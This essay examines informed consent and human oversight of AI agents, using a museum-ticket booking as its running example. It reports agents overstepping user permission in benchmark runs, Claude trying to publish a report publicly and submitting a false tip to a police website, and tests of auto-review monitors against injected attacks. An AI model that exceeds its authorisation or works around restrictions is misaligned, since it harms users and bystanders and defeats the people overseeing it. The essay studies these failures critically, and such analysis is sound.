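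Suppose the museum agent asks, "Pay for four tickets?" and the user taps "approve". Whether she has consented to the purchase depends on all four elements, although the developer could say that she has.

*Disclosure* is the easiest to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act under a certain description. When the user agreed to "pay for four tickets", she didn't agree to "pay for four non-refundable tickets that exclude the dinosaurs", although both descriptions fit the same payment.

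No prompt can include everything, so somebody has to decide which facts are material. Courts have used three standards for what doctors must tell patients: what the profession usually mentions, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. Any reasonable buyer would want to know that the tickets are non-refundable, so the second standard covers that fact. The missing dinosaurs matter only because of what these children want, so they fall under the third. An agent that has read the family's email may be better able than most doctors to meet that third standard.

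*Understanding* is harder to establish. The best argument for treating a click as consent is that the prompt was accurate and the user had every chance to read it. Similarly, some philosophers hold that a patient's consent is valid if she had a fair opportunity to understand, even if she didn't take it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk seems to have a duty to explain it again. Likewise, a developer whose data suggest that people approve prompts without reading them has a reason to change the prompts, even if the users were careless.

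*Voluntariness* is rarely a problem for a museum booking, because the user can refuse and buy the tickets herself. Her choice is still voluntary if only four tickets are left, just as a patient can freely accept the only drug that will save her. Pressure from the agent or its developer is more troubling. An agent might repeat a request after each refusal until she gives in, or an employer might require her to use an agent that won't start without access to her private messages.

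*Authorisation* requires the user to know that she is giving permission. If she taps "approve" just to clear a box from the screen, she may not have authorised anything. Even if she approves each step carefully, she may not have authorised the whole. *TwiC or treat?* makes this argument about trials that recruit from a larger group of patients already under study. Patients may have consented to every procedure and all data collection without autonomously authorising their part in the trial. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with agents, where steps that looked harmless by themselves could combine into something the user had forbidden.

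The click therefore shows that the user completed the procedure, which is enough for many actions. Nobody needs a briefing before an agent adds an event to her calendar. Medical consent also varies in strictness. American research rules, for instance, waive the information requirement for some studies with minimal risk. Fuller consent is worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive, hard to undo or harmful to somebody else.

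### Consent given in advance

If consent required knowing every step, nobody could consent to delegating a task to an agent, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. Medical researchers faced this problem with biobanks, which store tissue samples and health data for studies not yet planned. Many biobanks ask for *broad consent*, a single agreement to future research within stated limits.

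Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, defend broad consent by comparing it to asking a friend to order for you at a restaurant. You don't know what you will eat, but you have still made a good choice. You need to know how your friend will choose, which values will guide the choice and what it should achieve, rather than the details of each dish. For the museum visit, the user should know that the agent is looking for a date everyone can make, whether it puts price before flexibility, and when it will come back to her.

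Ordinary people seem to accept this reasoning. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) found that members of the public judged both broad and specific information sufficient for valid consent to research, though they rated specific information somewhat higher. They also cared a lot about whether the donor's wishes were fulfilled. Egg donation is very different from buying tickets, but users might judge an agent in the same way, caring less about each step than about whether it did what they wanted.

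Broad consent still has limits. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) distinguishes it from blanket consent, which allows any future use. Broad consent typically excludes some uses and adds safeguards, such as ethics review or a right to withdraw. A biobank can reuse a sample without asking again only if the new study falls within the scope of the original consent, as *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019) explains. US federal rules have allowed broad consent for this kind of research since 2018, and a review board usually checks each new use, according to *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (2025).

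A request to "arrange a family visit to the museum" plainly covers comparing dates and opening the booking page, and probably covers choosing a time. It doesn't cover buying an annual membership. It's less clear whether it covers moving a dentist's appointment, so the agent should ask, because the move affects something the user never mentioned and may be hard to reverse. The agent should also ask again if the facts behind her request change, such as when the price doubles. Sheehan and colleagues allow for new consent when a biobank changes its policies or who can access its data. Similarly, a user who gave an agent access to her email hasn't agreed to an update that also gives it access to her photos.

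The user should be able to narrow or withdraw her permission whenever she likes. Sheehan and colleagues argue that researchers should set the terms of participation in medical research, because it is a shared project that depends on expertise and stable commitments. They compare participants to airline passengers, who can't change the destination once the plane is taxiing, and contrast them with customers in a sandwich shop, who know best what they want for lunch. This part of their argument doesn't carry over to agents, because a family outing is much more like buying a sandwich.

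*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes to write such limits into law. Account holders could let an agent use their accounts, but the permission would be revocable and limited in scope, and they would remain the contracting party. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also argues for a right to delegate, and notes that the law of agency, which covers people who act for others, already recognises when a delegate oversteps. An agent that collected training data for its developer while running a user's errand would be doing wrong even if the errand went well.

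### How often agents exceed their permission

An agent can also overreach without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also deletes a few emails, which she hadn't asked it to do. They turn out to be promotions, so she has lost nothing.

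The researchers collected 44 documented cases of overreach and turned them into 286 simulated tasks. In each task, the agent could do what the user asked without overreaching, but nothing stopped it from going further. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination.

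Agents overreached their permission in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its permission. Overreach was almost as common at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so a test that checked only for such harm would have missed it.

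Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one. This doesn't follow from their results. They built the tasks from known cases of overreach and put the agents under pressure, so the rate in ordinary errands could be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark counted only forbidden actions the researchers had listed in advance and could have missed others.

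Agents that consulted the simulated user before completing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The association remained after adjusting for model, program, effort and type of task, though it doesn't prove that asking prevented the overreach. The simulated user was another model instructed to refuse any overreach the agent proposed, and real users are more lenient.

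*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent should ask before doing something the user didn't clearly authorise, but is useless if it asks about everything. Developers have three main ways to deal with this. The agent can ask the user about each action, the user can set standing rules in advance, or a model can check each action in the user's place (automatic review).

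### Approving one action at a time

An agent that asks before each action gives the user specific information while she can still refuse, but she may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them.

The 97% doesn't prove that people weren't reading. If 99 out of 100 prompts were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. Plans also differ from prompts, since a user may reject a harmless plan because she wants a different approach. But the figures do show that people readily push back when an agent gives them a whole plan to consider.

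Users' settings are stronger evidence that they are tired of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

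Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Adding the testers to the automatic review would have helped very little. They caught only six commands that the review had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

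Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers used a workspace set up for the study, so a dangerous command couldn't have harmed them. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it.

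The 13.6% catch rate is below the 20% needed for asking about the non-refundable museum tickets to be better than buying them without asking. But the user may well read a payment request more carefully than a tester reads a computer command.

### Letting a model decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews actions that could do real damage before they run. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

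Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written for an earlier version, explains how the reviewing model decides what the user has authorised. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The reviewing model treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission, and "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

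This version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own use. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as a request to tidy up some work or approval of a similar action earlier, as covering more than it did. A tired person clicking "approve", by contrast, might not notice the danger at all.

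Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in manual approval, auto mode would show a lower rate of serious harm even if it didn't prevent any.

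Other companies have made the same choice. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that automatic review in the coding tool Cursor blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. These figures measure how often the tool interrupts people, not how much harm it prevents. In testing, the developers also looked for requests that the reviewing model answered inconsistently, for example allowing the same request six times and blocking it four. They took this as a sign that their policy was unclear.

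A user who chooses automatic review gives a form of broad consent. She lets the agent act within limits and relies on the reviewing model to enforce them, much as a biobank donor relies on a review board. But a review board is meant to be independent of the researchers, whereas Anthropic makes both the agent and its reviewer.

Many users also never make that choice. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that the default would extend the following week to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can switch it off, but a user who ignores the notice hasn't authorised the change in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar issue in organ donation, where some countries presume consent unless a person opts out. Critics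 call this presumed consent a fiction, but a policy's benefits can justify it even if not everyone agreed to it. Anthropic's best argument for the default is likewise that most people are safer with it.

That argument rests on data from coding. The apps also handle email, documents and shopping, where the danger is more likely to be an invitation sent to the wrong person than a destructive command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

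### Standing rules

Standing rules look like a good compromise, since the user decides once and the program applies her decision every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them in August on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the task required.

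One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had classified actions beforehand as allowed or needing the person's approval. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
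| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group. These additions don't explain the gap between standing rules and approving each action, which was 25.0 points in the original randomised sample.

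The rules failed mainly because people mostly used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without interfering with the task, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

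Their caution was reasonable, since they had to write the rules without knowing what the agent would do. "Never spend money" would have stopped the agent from booking the ride they needed. It is harder to explain why they approved more overreach than the other groups when asked. Part of the reason may be that people who would have refused had already chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 40% in the table already includes everything the "never" rules blocked. People may also have relaxed because they had already set rules, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

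Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Someone offered $12 travel insurance may simply want it, and by approving the purchase she permits it. Before the simulated day, people had said how an agent should handle various examples. More worryingly, they later approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that matched an example they had marked "never". They may have changed their minds, but it seems at least as likely that the prompt made the action look more acceptable.

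The automatic review in Yan's study flagged all seven overreaching actions, but it then asked the person, who often approved them. Claude Code's review blocks the action first. The study therefore measured how people respond to a reviewer's questions, and a reviewer that always spots overreach still gives limited protection if people tend to approve what it flags.

Yan's participants also refused far more than Anthropic's testers did, blocking 60% of overreach when they approved each action. They read plain descriptions such as "post publicly that you are traveling", the whole study took about 11 minutes, and overreach made up more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people give better answers when they get few requests and can understand them. Yan's participants faced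 no real consequences and their agent was imaginary, and neither study shows what people do with their own money.

A standing rule would help more if it were specific. Instead of "ask before spending money", the museum user could set "allow up to four single-day tickets, never a membership, and ask about anything else". Yan suggests a program could propose such rules after seeing what a person repeatedly approves. It could also show people beforehand how many questions an "ask" rule is likely to produce. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so asking whether they feel in control won't reveal which design protects them.

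### Terms, cookies and consent given by agents

The museum's website may ask the agent to accept its terms of sale and, separately, to allow cookies, small files that can track a visitor. The law treats these two requests differently.

An agent can often bind its user to terms of sale. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-Sign Act also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. Both laws date from around 2000, when such agents were much simpler programs. Under these laws, a user whose agent buys museum tickets could have to pay for them on terms that nobody read, so her consent could be legally effective even though she didn't understand what she was agreeing to. If the agent bought an annual membership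 she had told it not to buy, she would have a stronger case that the action wasn't attributable to her, but the museum couldn't have known about her instruction.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent to cookies.

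The regulation doesn't say whether an agent's click can count as its user's affirmative action. The closest official guidance concerns browser settings that answer cookie requests in advance. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent say that such settings should still distinguish between purposes and name the companies involved. By that standard, an instruction to "accept whatever the site asks for" is almost certainly too vague. An instruction to allow one named company to measure visits is more likely to be valid. The simplest solution is for the agent to refuse optional cookies unless the user has said otherwise, because refusing doesn't require consent.

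*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that cookie banners have produced habituation instead of informed consent, and predicts the same result if agents ask for explicit consent to every decision. The paper also warns that consent without a clear scope can spread from agent to agent, until a person is dealing with parties they never meant to authorise.

When an agent in Claude Code gives part of its work to a subagent, the subagent receives that agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore has a reviewing model check the task at the handover, when the model can still compare it with what the user wrote. A museum agent that hires another company's agent to find train tickets would need a similar check, and the second agent should receive the limits the user set along with the task.

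### People who agreed to nothing

The user can give permission for her own email account, but the messages in it also contain information about other people, including her sister, who was writing to her and not to an agent. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which discusses an EU proposal that never became law, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol. The provider learns a lot about Carol, who has not consented.

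Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that Carol's rights don't override. The regulation also exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes, so the museum user is probably not breaking it by having the agent sort her own messages. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the tools for such uses, so the agent's developer can't treat the user's consent as the sister's.

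Researchers have only recently begun to study how agents affect people other than their users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, 38 of them published in 2026, and found 118 cases in which an assistant built for one person created a risk involving others. Of the 123 roles it recorded, 41 were recipients or others who communicated with a user through an assistant, and eight were people who merely appeared in somebody else's data. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, not how often each group is harmed. People who merely appear in the data may be the most neglected because they are the least likely to know that an agent was involved.

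Much of the risk comes from moving information to a place where it doesn't belong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents can carry information between parts of a person's life she would normally keep separate. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* gives the example of a home address, which belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. Similarly, the museum agent may need the sister's message to rule out a Saturday, but it doesn't need to tell the uncle why she is away.

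It would be impractical to get signed consent from each relative before reading emails from them, and people have long shown letters to a spouse or had an assistant answer them. But an agent can read years of messages at once, and copies may end up with a company the writers have never dealt with. It is therefore reasonable to expect the agent to open only the messages it needs and to use what it learns only for that task.

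The people an agent contacts have a somewhat different claim to informed consent. If a woman's agent sends her uncle an invitation to visit, he can decline it, but he may answer more frankly if he thinks only his niece will read his reply. If the invitation says that her agent is organising the visit and that he can ring her instead, he can decide what to write with that in mind.

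## Oversight and responsibility

If the agent invites the uncle for the wrong Saturday, he will probably hold his niece responsible, because the invitation came from her. Whether that is fair depends on whether she could have prevented the mistake. Overseeing an agent means noticing what it does wrong and preventing, stopping or repairing it. A person can be assigned to oversee an agent without being able to do any of this.

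### When oversight is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
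- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which is hard if she is exhausted or too bored to pay attention.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

The first condition rules out "pseudo-options", which seem to give a person influence but make no difference. A stop button that doesn't work is one example, and the stop messages Summer Yue typed to OpenClaw turned out to be another. How much power or knowledge a person needs depends on the stakes, so an arrangement that is good enough for a calendar entry may be inadequate for a payment.

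Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Read strictly, this definition excuses careless people too easily. A user who never opens the trace doesn't know that the agent picked the wrong date, so she lacks epistemic access and isn't responsible for the mistake. Most people would blame her at least a little if she could have found out in ten seconds.

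### Four forms of oversight

The oversight practices that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers take four forms: limits set beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. The researchers don't present the list as complete, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as they did. Still, all four forms could be used for the museum visit, and each tends to fail under a different condition.

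*Limits set beforehand* give the user the most power for the least effort. If a program blocks every payment until the user's sister confirms the date, the limit holds even when the user is asleep or on a train, so her self-control hardly matters. But she has to foresee what could go wrong, and she may not know enough to do that. For example, she may not think to forbid the agent from moving a dentist's appointment.

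*Joint planning* supplies some of that knowledge. The user sees the intended steps and can change them before they take effect. But at this stage neither she nor the agent knows that the dinosaur gallery needs a separate ticket, and she has less control once the work starts unless the agent must consult her when the plan changes.

*Live monitoring* can reveal a mistake while there is still time to stop it, but the user needs a working stop control within reach, has to understand what is on the screen, and has to keep paying attention long after it has become dull. If she does all this for the whole booking, the agent saves her very little work.

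Unlike setting limits, *later review* happens after the agent has acted. The user can have the complete record and plenty of time to read it, but the museum already has her money. She can still delete a calendar entry, apologise to her uncle and set a better limit for next time.

People who oversee their own errands rarely lack fitting intentions, but such intentions are a bigger concern at work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must guard against unfair results from an AI system and also invite only the best candidates. The two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An employee who has to check an agent's work and also meet a quota has the same difficulty.

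The forms available to a user depend on how the designers have arranged handover and visibility.

| Design | Limits beforehand | Joint planning | Live monitoring | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background agent that returns only a result | If a program enforces them | No | No | Of the result only |
| Editable plan | If the plan binds the agent | Yes | Only with a view of the work | By comparing the result with the plan |
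| Permission prompts | By choosing which actions need approval | No | Only of actions that trigger a prompt | If the program keeps a record |
| Live view with a stop or takeover control | No | No | Yes | If the program keeps a record |
| Log kept for later | No | No | No | Yes |

Live monitoring requires both a live view, so the user can see when the agent is making a mistake, and a control that lets her stop it.

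Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people overseeing agents should rely much more on decisions they make beforehand. Their example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The head of the group would object to this pattern but find nothing wrong with any single refusal. Having her approve every message would stop the pattern but defeat the purpose of having the agent.

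Baum and colleagues propose that the user write a "normative agenda". It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a situation, and the conditions under which it must return to a person. After each period of work, the user reviews what happened and revises the agenda. In the example, she might add that students take priority over journalists.

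This is a philosophical proposal, and the evidence on ordinary users is discouraging, since Yan's participants mostly used their standing rules to put off decisions. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete agenda on the first attempt, so they want it revised repeatedly. But revision depends on later review, and a user will notice the neglected students only if the log groups refusals by the kind of person refused. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that an agenda has no effect unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it.

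### Meaningful human control

The four conditions describe a person, but another line of philosophy asks when a whole system, including its designers and users, is under human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed their answer for the debate on autonomous weapons but meant it to apply more widely. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control, since that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

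*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It classified photographs correctly when they fit that pattern, but mistook a husky in snow for a wolf.

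The museum agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it books a Saturday when everyone is free, as the user wanted. It tracked her reason if it chose the date because everyone was free. But if it took the first date with four tickets left, it would have booked that Saturday even if the sister had been abroad. The user can't tell which happened from one successful booking, but a developer can test it by changing the sister's message and checking whether the agent changes the date.

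*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen with the museum agent. Its engineers may know that it misreads forwarded emails but expect users to check the dates, while the user agrees to check them without knowing that forwarded emails are a problem. A warning at the right moment would give the user the knowledge that tracing requires.

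The name "tracing" comes from an older idea about responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely by the time of the crash, but we trace the responsibility back to the decision to drink. The same reasoning applies to the careless user, who didn't know about the wrong date but had earlier decided not to look. Responsibility can also trace back to someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. If the agent keeps no readable record, the designers are at fault.

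Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the reasons a system tracks may be bad or may belong to somebody other than the user. An agent that steers families towards museums that pay its developer a commission tracks human reasons very well, but they are the developer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant, because they think it depends on the setting. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from the roles of the person who delegates, such as supervisor or colleague. On that view, the agent with the commission is outside the user's control, and a developer that claims its product is under "human control" should have to say whose control it means.

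### Blame without control

A company can also satisfy a demand for human oversight by appointing somebody to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

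One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

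In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide.

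Elish finds a structural reason for this in aviation's certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. Permission prompts invite the same reasoning. The program is judged to have worked because it asked and the user approved, even if the developer knows that users approve nearly everything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical case in which a chatbot recommends a harmful medicine and the nurse who was supposed to catch the error is blamed.

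Elish chose a few famous accidents, so they can't show how often the nearest person gets the blame, and the article includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and investigators had months to work before the story became public. Some of the operators who were blamed in other accidents did have some control. The Uber driver may have been watching a show, and the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had enough time and information to recover from a stall, although automation had left them poorly prepared for it. Elish's argument works best against placing *all* the blame on the nearest person.

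### Responsibility as an incentive

Naming a responsible person is still useful, because someone who expects to answer for a result has a reason to prevent a bad one. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the way people can. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) takes this idea furthest with a "blank check". Before switching on an autonomous robot, a person publicly accepts responsibility for whatever it does, including things she could neither foresee nor prevent. Nobody has to sign, so anyone who doubts the robot can leave it off. The threat of punishment therefore influences her at the one moment when she has full control, whereas a scapegoat chosen after an accident never had that choice.

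Accountability works as an incentive only for people who can do something about the risk. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that accountable people need both discretion and an aversion to punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the aversion. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which a drone crashed and overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't measure fault, but someone who feels unconnected to an outcome is unlikely to work harder to prevent it. Accountability can even backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it.

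Blaming the museum user for a wrong date might make her read the next payment request more carefully, but only the developer can make the agent better at reading her sister's emails. A developer who can pass every loss on to users has less reason to try. The argument from incentives therefore supports holding each party responsible for what it can change. The user can be held responsible for what she asked for, what limits she set and whether she ignored a clear warning, and the developer for whether the limits held, the warning appeared and the stop button worked.

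Responsibility doesn't have to mean punishment either. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who delegates to an agent is answerable for what it does even if she isn't at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Others can ask her to explain what happened. The uncle can reasonably expect an explanation and an apology from his niece, even if she did everything right. Champagne and Tonkens want blame and punishment to follow from accepting the blank check, which may make sense for an armed robot but would be excessive for a museum booking. A user who taps "start" also hasn't really made a public promise to answer for everything that follows.

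### Automatic review as oversight

If people make poor overseers, a model might do the job better. In Anthropic's experiment, automatic review caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also describes actions that the automatic reviewer blocked in the company's own offices. For example, after Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer stopped it and asked the user what to do.

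If the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, this is a strong argument. A common objection is that safer agents encourage people to delegate more, which could raise total harm, but the increase in delegation would have to be large. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If automatic review halved the harm per change, a 25% increase would still leave total harm 37.5% lower, and the number of changes would have to double to cancel the benefit.

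A safeguard can reduce harm without giving people control, however. A reviewer that blocks every harmful action but ignores what the user wants might stop the agent from sending the sister a list of the children's allergies because it contains medical information, even though the user asked for it to be sent. With manual approval, by contrast, a user who taps "approve" without reading has the final say over every action but prevents almost no harm.

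A developer should therefore measure harm by counting harmful actions, and measure control separately. The tracking condition suggests a test for control in which the action stays the same and only the user's instruction changes. The reviewer should allow the payment after "buy the tickets" and block it after "don't buy until my sister confirms". A reviewer that gives the same answer both times may still prevent a lot of harm, but it isn't enforcing the user's decisions.

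Control also depends on who sets the reviewer's rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the basic rules. Organisations can add actions that the reviewer must never allow, and their administrators can switch auto mode off. Auto mode ignores any of a user's own permissions that are broad enough to let commands bypass the reviewer, such as one that allows any Python program. The reviewer is also designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. These restrictions are sensible, but they mean that Anthropic's judgement overrides the user's within auto mode.

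Anthropic does much of the checking too, with some outside help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised synthetic attacks and shared the successful ones so that Anthropic could strengthen the reviewer. Apollo then tested the updated reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. This is a much better test than most because Anthropic couldn't tailor its changes to the second set of attacks.

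A second outside test provides little evidence of how well the reviewer works. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and none succeeded in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent. Both tests also dealt with deliberate attacks, so they don't show how well a reviewer handles an honest misunderstanding about tickets.

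Contesting the reviewer's decisions is harder still. A user can object when the reviewer blocks an action, because the work stops or the agent takes a different route. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user may learn of it only from the consequences. Salerno and colleagues cite a survey by Michael and Roesner that found commercial agents often make people choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions with limited transparency and control. A record of each action the reviewer allowed, with the rule it applied, would at least give the user something to challenge. The reviewer's decisions also affect her sister and the museum, who would still have no way to object.

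### What later review can repair

Reviewing an agent's work after the fact is difficult even for the company that built it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

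Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) describe one case from July, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

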